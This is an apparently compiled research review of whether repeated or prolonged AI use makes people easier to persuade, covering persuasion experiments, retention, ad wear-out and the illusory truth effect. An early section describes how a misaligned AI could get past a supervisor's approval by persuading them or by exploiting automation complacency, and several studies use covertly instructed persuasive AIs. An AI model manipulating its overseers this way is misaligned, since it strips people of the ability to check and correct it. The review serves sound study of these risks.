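# Does prolonged or repeated exposure to an AI make people easier to persuade?

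## What would it mean for exposure to make someone easier to persuade?

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT can persuade people. In experiments, a few minutes of chat typically shift people's opinions by several points on a hundred-point scale. A person's susceptibility is how far one standard persuasion attempt moves them at a given time. Exposure is contact with an AI, measured in minutes, conversations or months. Exposure might make people more susceptible as they get used to the AI, or less susceptible if they grow wary of it, as they have of advertising.

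Most experiments on AI persuasion test people in one short conversation with an AI they have not used before, whereas in daily life people return to the same service repeatedly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that the experiments understate how persuasive AI is in real life if repeated use builds trust, and overstate it if users learn from experience how far to rely on it.

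Greater susceptibility to persuasion also matters for people who supervise AI. They read a model's account of its own work, approve or refuse its requests, and look for signs of misbehaviour. Jones and colleagues argue that an unreliable or misaligned system (one that pursues different goals from its users) can do harm only to the extent that it persuades people to accept its conclusions or act on its advice. That claim is too strong for systems that act on their own, but it fits well where a supervisor must approve an action, because the system can get past the check by persuading the supervisor. If susceptibility rose during a shift, the supervisor would be a weaker safeguard at the end of it than at the start.

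### Cumulative effect, susceptibility and checking

Suppose an AI argues on three separate days for a new tax, and a listener's support for the tax, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises by 5 points on the first day, 4 on the second and 3 on the third. The cumulative effect, meaning the total shift in the belief, grew with each conversation and reached 12 points. But susceptibility fell, because the same effort raised support by 5 points on the first day and only 3 on the third. If the gains had been 3, 4 and then 5, the total would still have been 12, but the listener would have become easier to persuade. A researcher who measured support only before the first day and after the third could not tell whether the listener had become easier or harder to persuade.

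The sum also assumes that nothing fades between conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large British study, found that between 36% and 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. If someone moves 5 points in every monthly conversation and keeps 40% of the accumulated shift from one month to the next, their belief levels off about 8 points above where it began (5 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 8.3), even though their susceptibility has not changed.

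A person can also come to rely on an AI, meaning that they act on its output without checking it independently. For example, a programmer who has accepted two hundred correct suggestions from a coding assistant may accept the next one unread. No argument has persuaded the programmer, who may have no opinion about that code. Researchers who study automated systems use the term "automation complacency" for reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. A supervisor in this state could let a model's misconduct through without being persuaded of anything, and practice in resisting arguments would not help.

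People can also be persuaded by an AI they consider unreliable. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and participants saw the correct answer after each. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. In the fifth conversation, it still persuaded 61% of them to accept its answer to a question they had been unsure about.

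### Length, repetition and tiredness

Exposure can mean one long session or many sessions over weeks or years. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines a session as an uninterrupted period in which a user converses with a chatbot. Contact with an AI can also leave a person tired, though tiredness has other causes, such as poor sleep. A working day with an AI tends to combine long sessions, repeated sessions and tiredness, so observing busy users will not show which of them matters.

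Much depends on how prolonged and repeated exposure each affect counterarguing, a defence in which people produce objections, aloud or silently, while receiving a persuasive message. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, explain that it begins when people compare what they are hearing with what they already believe and notice a discrepancy. *The role of individual differences in resistance to persuasion* describes one way to measure counterarguing, which is to ask people how likely they are to think about or say why the other person's arguments are faulty. Counterarguing takes effort. Dismissing the source is another defence that takes less effort, because people have to judge only who is speaking and not each argument.

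People also draw on persuasion knowledge, which is their understanding of what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) introduced the idea to explain how consumers deal with advertisers and sellers. Fransen and colleagues say this knowledge grows with age and exposure to marketing, which would suggest that contact with AI makes people harder to persuade.

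Persuasion knowledge seems to help people resist being persuaded by chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut belief change by about 48%, while general trust in generative AI barely moved. So people can become harder to persuade without trusting AI much less, and a survey of trust would not detect the change. It is less clear whether users gain this knowledge without a warning. People can usually recognise an advertisement, but an assistant that mostly answers questions gives them little practice in spotting attempts to persuade them.

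A longer session gives an AI time to make more arguments and answer the user's particular objections, and the user may come to like it. It also gives the user time to get bored, think of replies and notice contradictions. The AI's behaviour can change too, so if persuasion weakens late in a session, the cause may be the AI rather than the person. Jones and colleagues instructed language models to defend assigned answers through five conversations in a row, and the models gave up their position in 0.8% of first conversations but 9.0% of fifth ones. Part of that rise may come from the choice of questions, and the newer model in their last experiment never gave up its position.

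Over many sessions, familiarity can turn into trust, and for some users into attachment. Repetition may also bore users; advertising researchers use the term "wear-out" for the phase in which a repeated message loses its effect. Regular users also have more chances to catch an AI's mistakes, if they can find out the right answer. Jones and colleagues had expected trust to build slowly, but in their fourth experiment the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, which left little room for good performance to raise the figure.

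Tiredness should weaken counterarguing, because counterarguing takes effort. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, while self-rated expertise in the subject gave no protection. This is consistent with an effect of tiredness, but it is a correlation between people, not a test of fatigue. Tiredness may also dull persuasion knowledge. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), as summarised in the lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, found that mental capacity affects whether people infer a motive to persuade. But tired listeners also take in less of an argument, so they may be hard to persuade with a detailed case, and they can still dismiss the source or just say no.

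### Belief and compliance

Compliance means doing or saying what someone asks, with or without believing it, as when a suspect signs a false confession to end a long interrogation. A change in susceptibility could therefore affect what people do without affecting what they think.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Most participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that had been secretly instructed to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. A control group talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and submit their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8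 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures, which suggests that changed beliefs did not produce the signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the effects on support for the petition and on signing it had a correlation of 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, the correlation was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the others. Attitudes also changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did.

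The comparisons covered only 15 and 8 conditions, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The participants were also taking a paid survey, and signing takes little effort. But the results are reason enough not to infer one kind of susceptibility from the other. A month with an AI might leave a person's opinions as firm as before but make them more willing to go along with a request. That willingness matters most for a supervisor, whose work ends in approving or refusing something, and a test of opinions alone would miss it.

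### The experiment that would isolate susceptibility

To find out whether exposure changes susceptibility, researchers would randomly assign people to different amounts of contact with an AI, say two conversations or twenty, and then give everyone the same persuasion attempt on a new topic. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except their exposure. The topic must be new because the AI may have already used its best arguments on an old one, or the listener's opinion may already be near the end of the scale. Either could produce the shrinking shifts of 5, 4 and 3 points in the tax example, but would not necessarily affect persuasion on another topic.

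Some people in each group should have a neutral conversation in place of the persuasion attempt, because answers can drift for other reasons. Suppose that answers move by 8 points after the attempt in the light-exposure group and by 9 in the heavy-exposure group, but that they move by 1 and 4 points after a neutral conversation. The attempt itself then accounts for 7 points after light exposure and 5 after heavy exposure:

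change in susceptibility = (9 − 4) − (8 − 1) = −2 points

The heavily exposed people became harder to persuade, even though their answers moved further. Testing some participants immediately and others after a night's rest would help distinguish tiredness from more lasting changes. Using an unfamiliar AI for part of the final test would show whether any change applies only to one trusted assistant or to AI in general.

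Jones and colleagues came close to this design. Their participants had four conversations with an adviser, whose accuracy the researchers randomised, and then a fifth on a new question. In their third experiment, students who learned the correct answer each time later followed a consistently right AI in 67% of cases and a consistently wrong one in 21%. Among students who got no such feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But everyone had the same number of earlier conversations, so the comparison shows the effect of an AI's track record, not of the amount of exposure. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a much longer trial, in which 2,028 UK adults had a conversation every weekday for four weeks. Its researchers also randomised the kind of AI people met, chiefly how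 strongly it sought a relationship with them, but kept the schedule the same for everyone.

Following users over time is easier than running such an experiment but cannot replace it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people over more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose, while their positive and negative attitudes toward AI both declined. Neither trend measures how much a persuasion attempt would change these people's views, though rising dependence might suggest that they became easier to persuade, and declining positive attitudes might suggest the opposite. AI products and the public mood also changed during the year, and without a comparison group, researchers cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effects of exposure. Comparing heavy users with light users does not solve the problem, because people who are already easy to persuade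 may be more likely to become heavy users.

Dropouts can also distort the results. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults discussed one topic with one model in four weekly sessions. Of 2,644 people who registered, 770 completed everything and passed the quality checks. If those who found the AI tiresome left early, the remaining group would look more receptive over time even if no individual had changed. Everyone who stayed had four sessions, so there is also no group with only one session to compare them with.

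Randomised trials also have limits. Mitchell and colleagues point out that participants drop out of long trials too, and that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may not behave as they would at home. It is hard to find participants with no previous exposure to AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) checked whether participants' use of other chatbots had distorted its results, and the main findings held. Such a check can correct for differences between participants, but it cannot show how they would have responded before they had ever used a chatbot, so an experiment begun now can measure only the effect of further exposure.

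## Does a longer conversation with an AI persuade more?

A conversation with an AI usually changes opinions more than a single written message does, but the difference seems to depend more on how much information the AI supplies than on how long the conversation lasts. There is little evidence about length itself, because researchers rarely control how long people talk. Most conversations in these experiments lasted roughly ten minutes, so we learn little from them about people who talk to a chatbot for hours or days.

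The experiments also measure how much a belief changes in total, not whether the person becomes easier to persuade as the conversation goes on. If twenty minutes of argument changes someone's belief more than ten minutes does, the reason may be that the AI made more points.

### Conversation compared with a single message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest experiments on the subject. Participants in Britain rated how far they agreed with a political statement, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 issues and involved 42,357 people, or 76,977 participants when those who took part more than once are counted each time. Participants could stop after two turns (a turn is one message from each side) and had to stop after ten. They earned nothing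 extra for staying longer, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

Other participants read a single 200-word message written by an AI. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the message moved opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the format must have caused the difference. But the conversations differed in more than length. The AI could answer each person's objections, people had to put their own views into words, and they probably read well over 200 words.

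Longer conversations were not necessarily more persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies, including "deep canvassing", in which it draws out a person's views and listens before it argues. Deep canvassing produced the longest conversations, according to the study's supplement. In the third experiment, AIs with this strategy and no personal information about the user sent 8.0 messages on average, while those told to provide facts and evidence sent 6.7. Yet deep canvassing persuaded people less than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Providing facts persuaded them most, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction.

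Changing the models themselves had a similar result. The researchers trained a scoring system to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Adding it to two open-source Llama models raised persuasion by 2.3 points, even though conversations became slightly shorter, falling from an average of 6.4 messages to 6.1 with the larger model and from 6.4 to 5.9 with the smaller one. Neither comparison tests length alone, since the content of the replies changed too, but both show that an AI can persuade more in fewer messages.

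The persuasive conversations contained many factual claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few strategies to compare, the true figure could be almost anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims and moved opinions by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy averaged 22.1 claims and moved opinions by 15.9 points, but about 30% of their claims were wrong, compared with 16% on average.

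### Information and elapsed time

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to separating the effect of information from the effect of time. Across four experiments, with 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, they compared AI with human persuaders, including members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI was more persuasive than every group. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but they moved opinions by 4.6 points less than the AI did.

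For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had persuaded people, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They closed some of the gap but remained 4.1 points behind the AI. A restricted AI, which had to write replies about as short as a debater's, and about as slowly, persuaded people exactly as well as the coached debaters did.

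| | Turns | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Factual claims per conversation | Persuasion relative to coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 6.5 | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 4.1 points more |
| Restricted AI | 6.4 | 55 | 92 | about 12 | no difference |
| Coached debaters | 4.7 | 59 | 110 | about 5 | – |

People had the same number of turns with both versions of the AI, so the number of exchanges cannot explain why one persuaded more. Time probably cannot explain it either. People talking with the restricted AI spent almost ten minutes waiting for replies (6.4 × 92 seconds), while those talking with the unrestricted AI hardly waited but had about 1,900 words to read, which takes most people around eight minutes. But the unrestricted AI delivered more than five times as many words and three times as many claims.

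The participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned both fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well people felt understood fell by only about half as much. If the restricted AI had lost its advantage mainly because it was less pleasant to talk to, enjoyment and feeling understood would probably have fallen more than the other two ratings.

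The number of claims does not explain everything, however. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of only about five. The coached debaters matched the restricted AI with less than half as many claims and in fewer turns, perhaps because they chose their points better. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of claims might matter because each one adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

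Each additional claim also seems to add less as claims accumulate. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.3 in the earlier British experiments, where most conversations contained far fewer claims. If this pattern holds, doubling the length of an already dense conversation would not double its effect, and an AI would eventually run out of good arguments. None of these experiments went on long enough to show when that would happen.

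The speed of an AI's replies may affect persuasion separately from their length. The restriction changed both the length and the speed of the replies, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to evaluate claims and think of counterarguments. If so, a slower conversation of the same length would be easier to resist, because people would have more time to think between messages.

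### An experiment in which conversation did not help

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on whether teachers' personal politics have a place in the classroom. GPT-4 tried to change each participant's position in one of four ways:

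- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique borrowed from therapy, in which people find their own reasons to change

All four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither kind of conversation clearly beat the generic message. The researchers had predicted that the interview would work best and the generic message worst.

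This result conflicts less with the earlier British experiments than it seems to. In those experiments, the effect of a conversation was about 50% larger than that of a single message. The same relative advantage here would be half of 2.5 to 4 points, or only 1.25 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed it.

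The amount of information may also account for part of the difference. Argyle and colleagues checked that their four approaches used similar arguments of similar quality, to isolate the effects of tailoring and interaction. If information is the main thing that persuades people, a conversation should have about the same effect as a single message containing much the same arguments. The motivational interview, like deep canvassing, also uses some turns to draw people out, when the AI might have presented evidence instead.

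The small size of all the effects in the American experiments is harder to explain. Possible reasons are that GPT-4 was an older model and that both topics were highly divisive. PsyPost, describing a 2025 *Nature* study of elections, suggests that AI may persuade most on single issues where voters' identities are less entrenched. But GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing position, which should have made the American effects larger, because people in the British experiments who began by disagreeing moved 15.2 points, compared with an average of 9.4.

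### People choose when to stop

When participants decide for themselves when to stop, comparing those who talked longest with those who left early can't show whether longer conversations persuade more, because the two groups will differ in other ways. Suppose half the participants are curious about politics, talk for nine turns and shift their views by 12 points, while the other half are impatient, leave after three turns and shift by 3 points. Long conversations would then appear four times as persuasive as short ones, even if everyone had made up their mind by the second turn. People who strongly disagree could also stay to argue, which would make long conversations look ineffective.

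Some researchers avoid this problem by making every conversation the same length, but then they have no shorter conversations to compare with. Carrillo and colleagues, for example, set every session at ten turns.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their opinion after every message of a four-turn conversation with GPT-5, which gives some idea of when opinions change. They sorted 84 people's ratings into two patterns. Just over half ended only about 4 points closer to the AI's position. The rest ended about 44 points closer, but they moved mostly early on and then drifted part of the way back. For these people, a shorter conversation might have had a larger immediate effect.

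*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) also reports that participants' views shifted early in the conversation. After each of five turns, participants rated how far they accepted a persuader's case. In the control condition, acceptance rose after the first turn but did not change significantly between the third and fourth turns or between the fourth and fifth.

Early movement in people's views does not prove that they grow more resistant as a conversation goes on. The AI may use its best arguments first, and being asked the same question after every message may encourage people to give consistent answers. These experiments did not randomly assign anyone to stop early, so they cannot show what a shorter conversation would have done.

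None of these studies randomly assigned people to shorter or longer conversations with an AI, and a brief search found no other study that did. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by assigning people to three or twelve turns and, separately, having the AI make ten or forty claims. If twelve turns persuaded people more than three with the number of claims held constant, that would show that length itself matters. Without that test, the best evidence is indirect, and it suggests that the amount of information matters more than the length of the conversation.

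### Whether people argue back

A longer conversation gives people more time to object, but this protects them from persuasion only if they do object. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments suggesting that people object less to an AI than to another person. The researchers told some participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with a fellow participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's view on questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

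This seems to be because people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, they rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it could not hold a real opinion or that its makers had fixed its opinion. When another person disagrees with us, we often try to change their mind and rehearse our own reasons in the process. People who do not expect to change an AI's mind may not rehearse their reasons in this way.

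These experiments randomised what people believed about their partner, not how much they argued, so they don't directly show that arguing less made people easier to persuade. That inference is plausible because counterarguing is a known defence against persuasion. But few people care deeply about when to exercise, and they may argue harder about immigration or their own work. They may also be less reluctant to argue with an assistant that readily gives way when users object, since it no longer seems impossible to persuade.

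Tomaino's result also complicates the comparison between fast and slow AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was human, and people rated the restricted AI as 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one. If more people took the restricted AI for a person, they may have argued back more, which could explain some of its lost persuasiveness. This is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because the ratings for argument strength and learning changed more than the rating for seeming human.

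### How much of the effect lasts

A shift in opinion matters less if it soon disappears. Retention is the share of the shift that remains later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found retention of 36% to 42% after a month, across two sets of conversations with GPT-4o. The effect fell from 8.8 points to 3.2 on ten selected issues, and from 9.0 points to 3.8 on a wider range of issues.

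The effect of the single written message faded less, falling by about half over the month, from 6.1 points to 3.0. The effect of conversation was nearly 3 points larger than that at first, but only 0.2 points larger after a month. The remaining difference may be larger, because the estimate for the message after a month is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 4.5 points. Still, most of the extra effect of conversation appears to have been temporary. An experiment that measured opinions only at the end of a session would overstate the lasting difference between a message and a conversation, and perhaps between a short conversation and a long one.

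Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for longer, asking 2,782 participants to rate the same issues again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about one-seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Opinions that people form with little thought tend not to last, so if the AI's rapid messages had worked only by preventing people from thinking, its effect should have faded faster than the humans', but it did not.

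The same team tested whether an effect on behaviour would last. People who had talked with an AI for a median of ten minutes gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had a neutral conversation. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

A smaller experiment measured attitudes at more points in time. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue for a legal market in kidneys, which most participants had probably never thought about. The 632 participants spent about four minutes either exchanging a few messages with the AI or writing down their own views. Sheen expected conversation to have lasting effects because it makes people work through the arguments. The AI group's attitudes had changed more than the control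 group's immediately afterward and after one week. After seven and eighteen weeks, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

Some of the effect may have remained after eighteen weeks. People who had talked with the AI were still about 0.3 points above where they had started on a nine-point scale, down from an initial shift of about 0.6, and the control group had not moved. But only 350 of the original participants remained, too few to rule out chance. In a second experiment, on kidney markets and free trade, people who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed their attitudes more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. An opinion may therefore outlast a person's memory of the facts that changed it, which would make it harder to correct later by showing that those facts were wrong.

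## What does hearing the same message many times do?

Repeating a message usually makes it more persuasive at first and less persuasive later. Advertising researchers call the first phase wear-in and the second wear-out. Repetition also makes factual claims seem truer. This effect levels off but does not seem to reverse unless people suspect that someone is trying to persuade them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with advertisements, spoken arguments and trivia, and many of these experiments were done before chatbots existed.

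Neither effect necessarily means that people have become easier or harder to persuade in general. Someone who is sick of one car advertisement may respond as readily as ever to an advertisement for something else. But if an AI repeats the same points day after day, the effect could add up to a large one, or people could get tired of hearing them.

### Why persuasion rises and then falls

The usual explanation is the two-factor account, which the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1970. The first factor is that people need time to get used to a message and take it in, so early repetitions help. The second is tedium, which builds up slowly and eventually makes people inclined to object. Here is an example with invented numbers, in points on an opinion scale:

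| Times heard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from taking in the message | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Loss from tedium and objections | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Overall shift in opinion | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Persuasion follows an inverted U as a message is repeated, because tedium eventually grows faster than understanding. The third hearing adds 2 points to the gain from understanding and 1 to the loss from tedium, so the overall shift still grows. The fourth adds 1 to the gain and 2 to the loss, so the shift begins to shrink, even though people are still taking in more of the message.

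Cacioppo and Petty (1979), in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, found that agreement with spoken arguments rose and then fell with repetition. In their second experiment, people heard the same message one, three or five times in a row, rated how far they agreed with it and listed their thoughts. Agreement was highest after three hearings. Counterarguing fell at first and then rose, while thoughts about unrelated things became more common.

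A few repetitions therefore weakened one of people's main defences, and further repetitions strengthened it again. Better memory does not explain the early rise in agreement, because the number of arguments people could recall was almost unrelated to how far they agreed. *Repeated Messages*, a summary of the research, explains that moderate repetition gives people time to work through the arguments and see their force, but that tedium or reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing, later leads them to attack the message. People listed their thoughts after giving their ratings and may have been justifying them, which makes the lists weaker evidence. Also, few people outside a laboratory hear the same argument five times in a row.

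Repetition can also change how carefully people examine a message. Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) measured this in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing* by comparing strong arguments with weak ones, since careful listeners should find the strong ones much more convincing. Repetition widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments when the topic mattered to people personally, and narrowed it when the topic did not. This suggests that, with repetition, people who have a stake in an issue get better at spotting a weak case, while others pay less attention to its quality.

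### How many repetitions it takes

*Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) combined the results of many advertising experiments. Attitudes were most favourable after about ten viewings. Recall rose at a steady rate and did not level off before the eighth viewing.

The number of repetitions needed varies with the audience and the schedule. According to *Want to get your brand 'on top of mind'?*, Zuidgeest's summary of the meta-analysis for marketers, people who care little about a purchase need more repetitions, while those who care a lot quickly become familiar with the advertisement and then bored by it. Spacing out the viewings strengthens their effect on attitudes, perhaps because people have time to connect the message with what they already know.

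The type of message probably matters too. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites another meta-analysis, which found that people's liking for neutral, unfamiliar things kept rising simply from seeing them repeatedly, up to about 62 times. The comparison with the figure for advertisements is rough, because an advertisement takes longer to watch than a shape or a word, but messages with an obvious purpose seem to start losing their effect after fewer repetitions.

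The best number of repetitions in a laboratory may not be the best number in everyday life. Participants have to watch what the researchers show them, often several times within an hour. At home, people look away, leave the room or skip the advertisement, and days may pass before they see it again. Ten viewings in a laboratory might therefore correspond to far more than ten broadcasts. Forced viewing could also make people more bored than they would be at home, because they cannot escape it, or make them learn more, because they have little else to attend to.

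Inattention may explain why seeing a brand's advertisements too often can weaken people's memory of it. Craig, Sternthal and Leavitt (1976), in *Advertising wearout*, showed people print advertisements very many times and found that recall of the brand name declined. This no longer happened in a second experiment, which controlled for inattention and reactance. But Calder and Sternthal (1980), in *Television commercial wearout*, found that repeated commercials lowered viewers' opinions of both the commercials and the products, even when the researchers used techniques designed to hold attention.

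Wear-out may be temporary. Kronrod and Huber (2019), in *Ad Wearout Wearout*, found that annoyance with a heavily repeated advertisement fades faster than memory of the brand, so the repetition can still benefit the brand later. In the numerical example, suppose that after a few weeks the tedium has gone and half of the gain remains. Six hearings would then leave a shift of 6 points and three would leave 4.5, compared with 1 and 7 immediately after the hearings.

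### Varying the message

Advertisers try to delay wear-out by changing the advertisement. Schumann, Petty and Clemons (1990), in *Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation*, tested two ways of doing this. Students watched a slide show that included advertisements for an invented pen. The researchers promised some students a free pen of their choice at the end, to make the pen matter to them. The others expected to choose a different product.

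In the first experiment, the researchers varied the endorser, layout and wording of a pen advertisement but kept the same six arguments. Students who did not expect to choose a pen liked the product less after seeing one version four times than after seeing it once. Those who saw four different versions liked it about as much as those who had seen a single advertisement once. After eight viewings, varying the advertisement no longer helped. Variation made no difference to how much students who expected to choose a pen liked the product.

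The second experiment varied the advertisements' arguments but kept their appearance the same. This time variation helped only the students who expected to choose a pen. They liked the advertised pen more after three advertisements with different arguments than after three identical ones. The benefit again disappeared with more repetition, here by the fifth viewing. Each group had only 20 to 30 students, and some differences narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is uncertain when variation stops helping.

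New wording and pictures eventually stopped working, and Schumann and colleagues suggest that students may have grown tired of the theme itself. Every version in the first experiment used the same theme, an endorsement of the pen by someone from a different profession.

Too much variation can cause a different problem. Innovations Report's *Spaced out* describes 2005 research in which varied advertisements helped people remember a product, but could do harm if a new version did not remind them of an earlier one. Someone who does not connect the two benefits less from having seen both.

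### The illusory truth effect

Repetition affects beliefs about facts as well as liking for products. People tend to rate a statement as truer because they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated it in 1977. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes their experiment, in which students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others in only one. Students gave the repeated statements higher truth ratings, whether they were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") or false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials").

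The leading explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. That is often reasonable, since in daily life people hear true statements more often than any particular false one. But it also means that repetition can make a claim more credible without any new evidence. The effect may not always be specific to truth. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* notes that most experiments ask only about truth, so repeated statements might also seem more likeable or important.

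*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants to measure how much truer a statement seems when it is repeated. The estimated effect was 0.37 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. It was 0.41 for trivia and similar statements but 0.17 for news headlines. Headlines often come from experiments on misinformation, where the claims are less ambiguous and people may read more cautiously, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to claims that people have reason to doubt.

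Repetition can make statements seem truer for weeks. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found this effect in tests given immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later.

#### How the effect flattens

Hassan and Barber tested much heavier repetition than most researchers had. They showed people obscure but true statements, such as that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days, and asked how interesting each one was. A week later, participants rated the truth of these and some new statements on a scale from 1 to 6. Their average ratings were:

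| Times shown a week earlier | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, showing a statement once beforehand raised its rating by 0.62 points, and showing it 26 more times raised the rating by a further 0.61 in total. Hassan and Barber attribute the diminishing effect to habituation, the weakening of a response to something encountered repeatedly. Each repetition makes the statement easier to process, but by less than the one before.

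The experiments had only 51 and 57 participants in the final analysis, and many others dropped out. In the first session, participants spent about an hour reading trivia, so they may have been bored and inattentive, which could have made the effect larger. Even so, ratings showed no sign of falling after heavy repetition.

Repetition might lower belief if people feel that someone is trying to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which Koch and Zerback gave people a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared in it one, three, five or seven times. Repetition directly made the claim more believable, but it also lowered belief by making readers trust the speaker less and see the interview as an attempt to persuade them. Koch and Zerback separated these influences with a statistical model and did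 not vary suspicion directly, so their explanation is less well supported than the basic illusory truth effect. But it fits the two-factor account, in which repetition helps and harms a message at the same time.

#### Knowledge and implausible claims

Neither knowing the facts nor holding an opposing opinion fully protects people from the effect of repetition. In experiments by Fazio and colleagues, repetition made people more inclined to accept statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". The researchers tested knowledge in a separate group, so some participants may not have known the right answer. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the same effect in people who reject the general position behind the claims.

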